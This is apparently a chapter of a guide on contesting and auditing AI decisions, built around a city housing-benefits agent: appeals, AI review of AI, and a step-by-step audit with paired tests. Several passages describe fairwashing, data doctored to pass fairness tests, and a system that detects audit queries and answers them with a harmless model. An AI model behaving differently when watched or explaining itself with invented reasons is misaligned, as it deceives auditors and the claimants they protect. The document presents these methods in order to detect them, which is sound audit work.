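Both explanations reduce appeals by two-fifths. With the useful letter, people challenge three times as many wrongful refusals as they did with no explanation, while with the reassuring letter they challenge fewer. The reversal rate would be misleading here too. If every appeal reaches the right result, 50 percent of appeals succeed with the useful letter and 10 percent with the reassuring one, although the office made the same mistakes in both cases.

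The Dublin results give some reason to suspect that explanations discourage appeals by reassuring people. A general account of how an AI works doesn't help a person check her own case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the particular recommendation did. The researchers found that explanations raised trust mostly by making people feel respected. Respect is worth having for its own sake, and a court does treat people better when it explains itself, but it could produce the same feeling with a polite letter about a faulty system. The participants also had no real case, so they had no private knowledge that would let them recognize a wrong ruling. The housing claimant knows that she lent the money, so she might still appeal after reading a reassuring description of the agent.

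The study therefore measures a gain in perceived legitimacy. To find out whether the explanation reduced contestability, researchers would have to give some participants a ruling with a mistake they could discover, and see whether the explanation made them more or less likely to challenge the ruling.

### From one appeal to a better rule

A successful appeal may leave the rule that caused the mistake in place. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, though an appeal would have brought the question to a more public hearing. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not rely on them. Each person who won escaped a debt, but the agency kept sending notices based on averaging for more than two years.

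Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to read number plates and fine drivers who have not paid for parking. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) recounts that officials realised only after the system was in use that some drivers had a good excuse, such as unloading at the kerb. The city then added a human check before each fine and a web page where drivers can see the photographs and object. The human check also helps drivers who would never have complained.

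Individual appeals rarely lead to such changes without help, because a person who has won has little reason to continue, and a person with one case cannot see the pattern. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue for contestation by groups as a check on error and on the exclusion of people the designers overlooked. They name three conditions for it: people can organise, power is divided so that the body under challenge does not control the outcome, and outsiders have independent information. They write about companies that develop AI, but the conditions fit a benefits office too. For example, a tenants' association that collected refusal letters could notice that many mentioned regular transfers.

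The city could do part of this itself. Once the claimant wins, the city could search its files for other refusals based on regular transfers from a private person, and write to the people who were refused without waiting for them to appeal.

### Whether an AI may review another AI

A language model could read all 9,800 unchallenged refusals in a day, which no team of caseworkers could do. It could also answer an appeal in minutes, while a person behind on her rent may otherwise wait 45 days. Even so, most of the schemes above reserve at least part of the review for people. The Digital Services Act allows software to help with complaints if qualified staff supervise and the decision is not purely automated. Colorado's August draft appears stricter because it bans automated decision-making technology from assisting in a human review. But the law's definition of that technology excludes tools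 used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review. A reviewer could apparently still start from an AI's summary of the file, and if the summary omitted the friend's message, she might never know it existed.

A second model may also be less independent of the first than a second person would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A benefit claim can only be granted or refused, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The city would therefore need to know how often the reviewing model errs on the cases the first one got wrong, and the reviewing model's general accuracy could be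 a poor guide to that. If both models receive only the bank statements, neither can identify the loan.

These objections apply mainly to letting a model reject an appeal. A model that may only grant an appeal or pass it to a person can do much less harm to claimants. If it grants appeals too readily, the city loses some money, and people may learn which phrases lead to approval, so staff would have to check a share of the grants. In the claimant's case, such a model would read her friend's message, match the amounts to the three transfers and approve the claim the same day. If it did not approve the claim, a caseworker would phone her before the refusal became final.

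## How to audit an AI system's reasons and appeals

The city can rewrite its letters, test its agent for bias and open an appeals desk, but without an outside auditor, claimants and voters would have to take its word that these measures work. How much an auditor can establish depends on what the city lets her see. The refusal letters are the easiest evidence to get, but also the weakest.

### The bouncer's excuse

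*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote decision system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, so he tells one man that his white shoes are the problem. The man can see that he is wearing white shoes, but he can't check whether the bouncer refuses everyone who wears them.

The proof that one explanation is never enough is short. Split a person's features into permitted ones, $x_l$, and forbidden ones, $x_d$, and let *C* be the system that really decides. A legitimate system gives the same answer whatever the forbidden features are:

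$$C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d') \quad \text{for all } x_l, x_d, x_d'$$

A dishonest deployer computes its real decision, *y* = *C*(*x*), then invents a legitimate system *C′* that gives this person the same answer, and explains *C′* instead of *C*. Such a system always exists because it has to match only one decision. For any given person, half of all possible legitimate yes-or-no systems answer yes and half answer no. The resulting explanation fits the person's facts and the decision, and mentions nothing forbidden.

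An auditor can expose a false explanation by comparing the decisions made about two people. If they share all the permitted features but get different decisions, a forbidden feature must have affected the outcome. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an *incoherent pair* and prove that every system that uses forbidden features has at least one.

Deployers mostly give reasons to the people they refuse, so a collection of refusal letters is unlikely to include anyone to whom the stated reason applied but who was accepted. A tenants' association could collect many letters that cite regular transfers and never hear from claimants who had the same transfers and got the benefit. The public database of platform notices is no better for this purpose because, as Ranucci and colleagues point out, it omits the posts. Stated reasons can also be incomplete without anyone lying. The city's letter left out the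 influence of the claimant's surname because nobody at the city knew about it.

### Explanations chosen to look fair

Researchers call the deliberate version *fairwashing*. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, a program that searches for simple lists of rules that closely imitate an unfair model but look fairer than it is. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that rules built to justify one set of decisions could also justify later ones, so a deployer would not need new rules for each complaint. They also found that fairwashing could carry over from one model to another.

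An organisation may not need a false explanation either, since it can choose among several true ones, like the employer who mentions only a missing PhD. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a refused applicant only that she would have got the loan with twice her income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews methods for detecting fairwashing and notes that none can eliminate it in general. One method checks whether the simple rules used to explain a model imitate it less well for some groups than for others, but any simplified copy will show some gap of this kind.

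Other attacks target auditors. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes stealthy sampling, a 2025 technique that exploits LIME, which explains a decision by making many slightly altered versions of the case. The deployer shows the auditor and the affected person different sets of altered cases, which hides the discriminatory pattern. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how a company could doctor the data it hands over so that its treatment of two groups passes a standard fairness test, and presents statistical tests to detect the doctoring.

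These attacks are possible because the company controls what the auditor sees. *Fairness Auditing* (2026), which studies how far a company can manipulate an audit, cites two defences from 2025 that reduce this control. One uses a second source of data, and the other uses the auditor's prior knowledge.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
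|---|---|---|
| Notices only | Whether letters state a rule, specific facts and a route to appeal | Whether the stated reason drove the decision |
| Queries to the system | Whether changing a fact changes the decision | Whether real claimants get the same system |
| Logs and prompts | Which instructions, documents and model version produced a real decision, and what the reviewer did | Whether some untested fact also counted |
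| The model itself | The effect of any fact she thinks of testing, with no limit on queries | Which facts she has not thought of |

Logs matter most for appeals, because an auditor can use them to find that a reviewer never opened the friend's message, or confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes. No number of queries to the agent would uncover that. An auditor who could read the prompts would also find the line about regular transfers from private persons, which might otherwise take hundreds of queries to infer.

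Having the model itself helps an auditor less than one might expect, because tools that read its internal activity did not help Karvonen and colleagues predict the effects of edits. Similar tools did help in earlier exercises where an investigator had to find a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide, so they may be more useful for finding something a supplier has deliberately concealed than for finding a bias nobody intended. The auditor can test the effect of the surname without having the model itself, by changing the surname and running the file again.

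### The audit, step by step

For the housing agent, queries together with logs and prompts would be enough for the following audit:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the refusal threshold and any supporting software.
2. Draw real cases at random from past decisions, including claims the city granted.
3. Rerun them unchanged and compare the results with the logs.
4. Change one fact at a time, including facts that the letters never mention.
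5. Compare each change in the decision with the stated reason.
6. File test appeals, some with sound objections and some with unsound ones.
7. Give the letters to people and see whether they can find something to rebut.

The city can commit to its prompt and settings by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of them, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. This keeps the text secret while letting the auditor confirm later that she tested what the city was using. Le Merrer and Trédan hoped cryptography could make explanations provable. A zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could in principle show that a particular secret model had produced a particular decision. That would stop a supplier from swapping in a better model for the audit. It would not reveal which facts mattered, and a biased model would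 pass as easily as a fair one. The auditor would still have to change facts and compare results.

Rerunning unchanged cases is an easier way to check whether the system has been replaced. If the agent refused 30 percent of a large sample of claims when they were originally decided and refuses 18 percent of the same files now, the auditor is probably not testing the system that decided them.

An auditor who changes the surname on a claim has to change it on the form, the tenancy agreement and every bank statement, because a mismatch would give the agent a legitimate ground for suspicion. She might also change the street, the language of a supporting document or the order of the pages. She should also remove the ground stated in the refusal letter, in this case the three transfers. If the agent still refuses the claim, the letter gave the wrong ground or left out another.

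A letter may omit facts that should affect the decision. For example, a letter about undeclared income need not discuss the claimant's rent, even though a higher rent may properly lead to a different result. The auditor therefore counts an *unexplained change* only when the decision changes and neither the rules nor the two letters account for the difference.

### What 299 clean pairs show

A pair consists of an original file and a copy with one fact changed. Suppose the auditor tests *n* pairs with different surnames and finds no unexplained change. If the true rate of such changes were *p*, the chance of that clean result would be (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To claim at 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, she needs enough pairs to make a clean result unlikely at a rate of 1 percent:

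$$0.99^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

She therefore needs 299 pairs. One unexplained change would not have to end the audit, but she must choose the sample size and the number of changes she will tolerate before she starts:

| Unexplained changes allowed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

If the city fixes a fault and retests the agent, it needs a fresh sample of files, because an agent adjusted until it passes on the same 299 files may work correctly only on those.

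The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the pairs independently and at random from the claims she wants to describe. She learns less from 30 tenants of one landlord, with near-identical papers, than from 30 unrelated tenants. The result covers only one version of the agent, the fact she changed and the alternatives she tried, so a clean result for surnames is no evidence about streets. If she tests ten facts and wants 95 percent confidence in all ten conclusions together, a simple correction raises the requirement to 528 pairs for each fact.

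The calculation also assumes that a pair reveals a change whenever there is one, which fails when the agent's answers vary between runs. The agent refused the original claimant in 96 of 100 runs. Two runs of her unchanged file would therefore disagree about 8 percent of the time by chance, so comparing single runs would produce many false alarms. The auditor could run each version 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues do, and count a change only if the refusal rate moves by, say, 50 percentage points. Finding no such change in 299 pairs would support a narrower conclusion, that fewer than 1 percent of claims are subject to an effect that large (give or take the noise left in 30 runs). Detecting smaller effects requires the test for imbalance that researchers have used on hiring and loan decisions.

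Even a rate below 1 percent may be a serious problem, because up to 500 of the city's 50,000 claims could be affected. These might be concentrated among borderline claims, where a surname is most likely to change the decision. If one claim in 100 is borderline and the surname decides half of those, the overall rate is 0.5 percent, and a random sample of 299 pairs would show no effect about 22 percent of the time. The auditor should draw a separate sample of borderline claims and report its results separately.

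Pairs that reveal the use of a forbidden feature can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit records and replaced applicants' forbidden features with those of other real applicants. Changing sex and marital status altered 0.27 percent of decisions, and changing whether the applicant was a foreigner altered 2.27 percent. At the lower rate, an auditor testing 299 pairs would find no changed decision about 45 percent of the time. Changing all four forbidden features at once, including age and employment, altered 4.25 percent. An auditor with a small budget could start by changing several features together and test them separately only if a decision changes, although effects in opposite directions may cancel out.

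### Test appeals and readers

Sending invented claims to a benefits office without permission could be a crime, so the auditor needs the city's agreement. The head of the office can know which cases are invented, but the reviewers should not. Someone has to cancel the cases before the city pays them. Each test case begins with a refusal that the auditor knows is right or wrong. She appeals with either a sound objection, such as a friend's message that matches the transfers, or an unsound one, such as a receipt for something else.

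She needs both sound and unsound appeals, because an office that grants 90 percent of the sound ones may also grant 85 percent of the unsound ones. She can use fewer appeals than pairs if she accepts a weaker conclusion. By the same formula, 59 sound appeals with no wrongful rejection support the conclusion that the failure rate is below 5 percent. She should also follow each successful appeal through to the payment system, and note whether the office accepts the friend's message but then refuses the claim for a reason it left out of its first letter.

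In the last step, the auditor gives each letter to two people who have not seen the file, preferably former claimants or advice workers. They write down what they would dispute and what evidence they would send. The auditor then creates a version of the file in which the objection is true, adds the evidence, and runs the case again. A letter passes if its readers can identify a ground for dispute and the decision changes when their objection is true.

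Asking readers to rate the letters for clarity would be easier, but it would reward good writing. Some systems give no written reasons, including three of the four specialised moderation systems that Chance and Chang tested. A platform using one of these would need another program or a person to write its notices, and the auditor would have to test that program or person together with the system that decides.

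### When the system recognises the auditor

A deployer that can detect an audit can make its system behave well only during the audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2020 demonstration of this by Slack and colleagues. Explanation methods generate artificial cases that typically look unlike the data a model learned from. Their system detected queries of this kind and used a harmless model to answer them, while a biased model answered the rest.

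When Le Merrer and Trédan gave applicants a random value for one forbidden feature, such as any age from 18 to 100, about 8 percent of decisions changed. When they used values from real applicants, changing a single feature altered about 1.5 percent of decisions on average. An auditor can find more incoherent pairs with strange profiles, but the provider can spot those profiles more easily. The provider can also limit the number of queries or ban whoever sends too many.

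Test claims are hardest to spot when they are real files with one plausible change. The auditor should send them through the same channel as live claims and spread them over several weeks. Afterwards, she can check the logs to confirm that test and live claims went to the same model version with the same prompt. A supplier determined to cheat may still detect the tests, but these steps make that harder. They also address the fact that test accounts sometimes run on a different version of the software for innocent reasons.

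### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The largest programme of outside audits covers online platforms. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can come under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which includes independent audits and access for researchers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this tier in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

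The auditors sometimes contradict the companies. Pornhub again declined to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The first year's rating was evidently not enough to change the policy.

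Scott and Jahangir also caution that this year's documents do not address whether companies keep users safe. The documents assess companies against the systemic risks that the Act lists, such as illegal content and threats to free expression. A platform could do well in that assessment even if no one had changed one word of a removed post to test whether the stated reason was the real one. The platforms also pay for the audits, and *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) cites research that found it unclear how independent the auditors are.

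Article 40 gives researchers who don't work for the platforms a legal route to data. One part covers public data, which most platforms supply through special interfaces. But *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) finds from earlier studies that these data differ from what ordinary users see, and that platforms can choose which formats, account types and historical records to include. An auditor who relied on such an interface alone would again see only what the company had selected.

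The other part covers internal data, which could include moderation guidelines and logs. Researchers must show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU and that their request is proportionate, according to the *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. The regulator decides most requests because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

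Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They and a colleague wanted data on paid political content on TikTok, including reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They failed five of the seven criteria, according to their account, *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). They had not adequately shown that they were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure, and their proof of university employment was in the wrong language. They now advise researchers to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

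The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported on 20 May that no researcher had yet obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that a conference speaker said in mid-September that regulators had still approved none. By then, almost a year after the portal opened, nobody had used it to check a platform's reasons against its internal records.

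Strict vetting makes sense because the records contain private messages, reports of abuse and other things that users never meant to publish. A housing office's records also contain private material, such as bank statements. One solution is to have the auditor work where the data is held. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, mentions secure processing environments, where researchers can work with sensitive data under controlled conditions, and requires platforms to supply documentation such as change logs. The city could let its auditor run her pairs on the city's computers and take away only the counts. She could still publish her method and the list of facts she changed, but other researchers would have to visit the same computers to check her results.

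### The 2027 action on recruitment

Data protection authorities don't have to apply for access in this way, since the GDPR already lets them demand information from a deployer. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated recruitment as the subject of its next coordinated enforcement action, which will start during 2027. National authorities can decide whether to join. The action will examine tools that screen job applicants, including AI tools, and will focus on the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and the related right of access.

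Hiring systems are well suited to paired tests, in which an authority submits the same CV with a different name, age or address. The authority could also compare the reasons an employer gives rejected applicants with the changes that alter the result. An authority that only sends questionnaires would mostly learn what employers believe about software they bought from someone else.

Because the action focuses on solely automated decisions, an employer may reply that a recruiter approves every rejection. The authorities would then first have to test whether that approval is more than a formality. The action also will not cover public benefits, so it will not directly help the housing claimant, although a method that works on CVs could also work on her city's agent.

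### What an audit would cost

Computing is unlikely to be the main expense. Karvonen and colleagues found that investigations with Claude Opus cost a dollar or two each, and that a cheaper model could run successful ones for less than a tenth of that. For the housing agent, testing 299 pairs with 30 runs of each version takes 17,940 runs, or about €900 for each fact tested at an assumed five cents a run.

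People's time costs far more. Caseworkers must handle the test appeals alongside real ones, and other people must read the letters and judge whether the rules account for a changed decision. At an hour each, 59 sound and 59 unsound appeals would take a reviewer about three weeks. The city could therefore rerun the paired tests whenever it or the supplier changes the agent, and repeat the appeals and the reading once a year. The council should choose the auditor and receive her report directly, because the benefits office has an interest in a favorable result.
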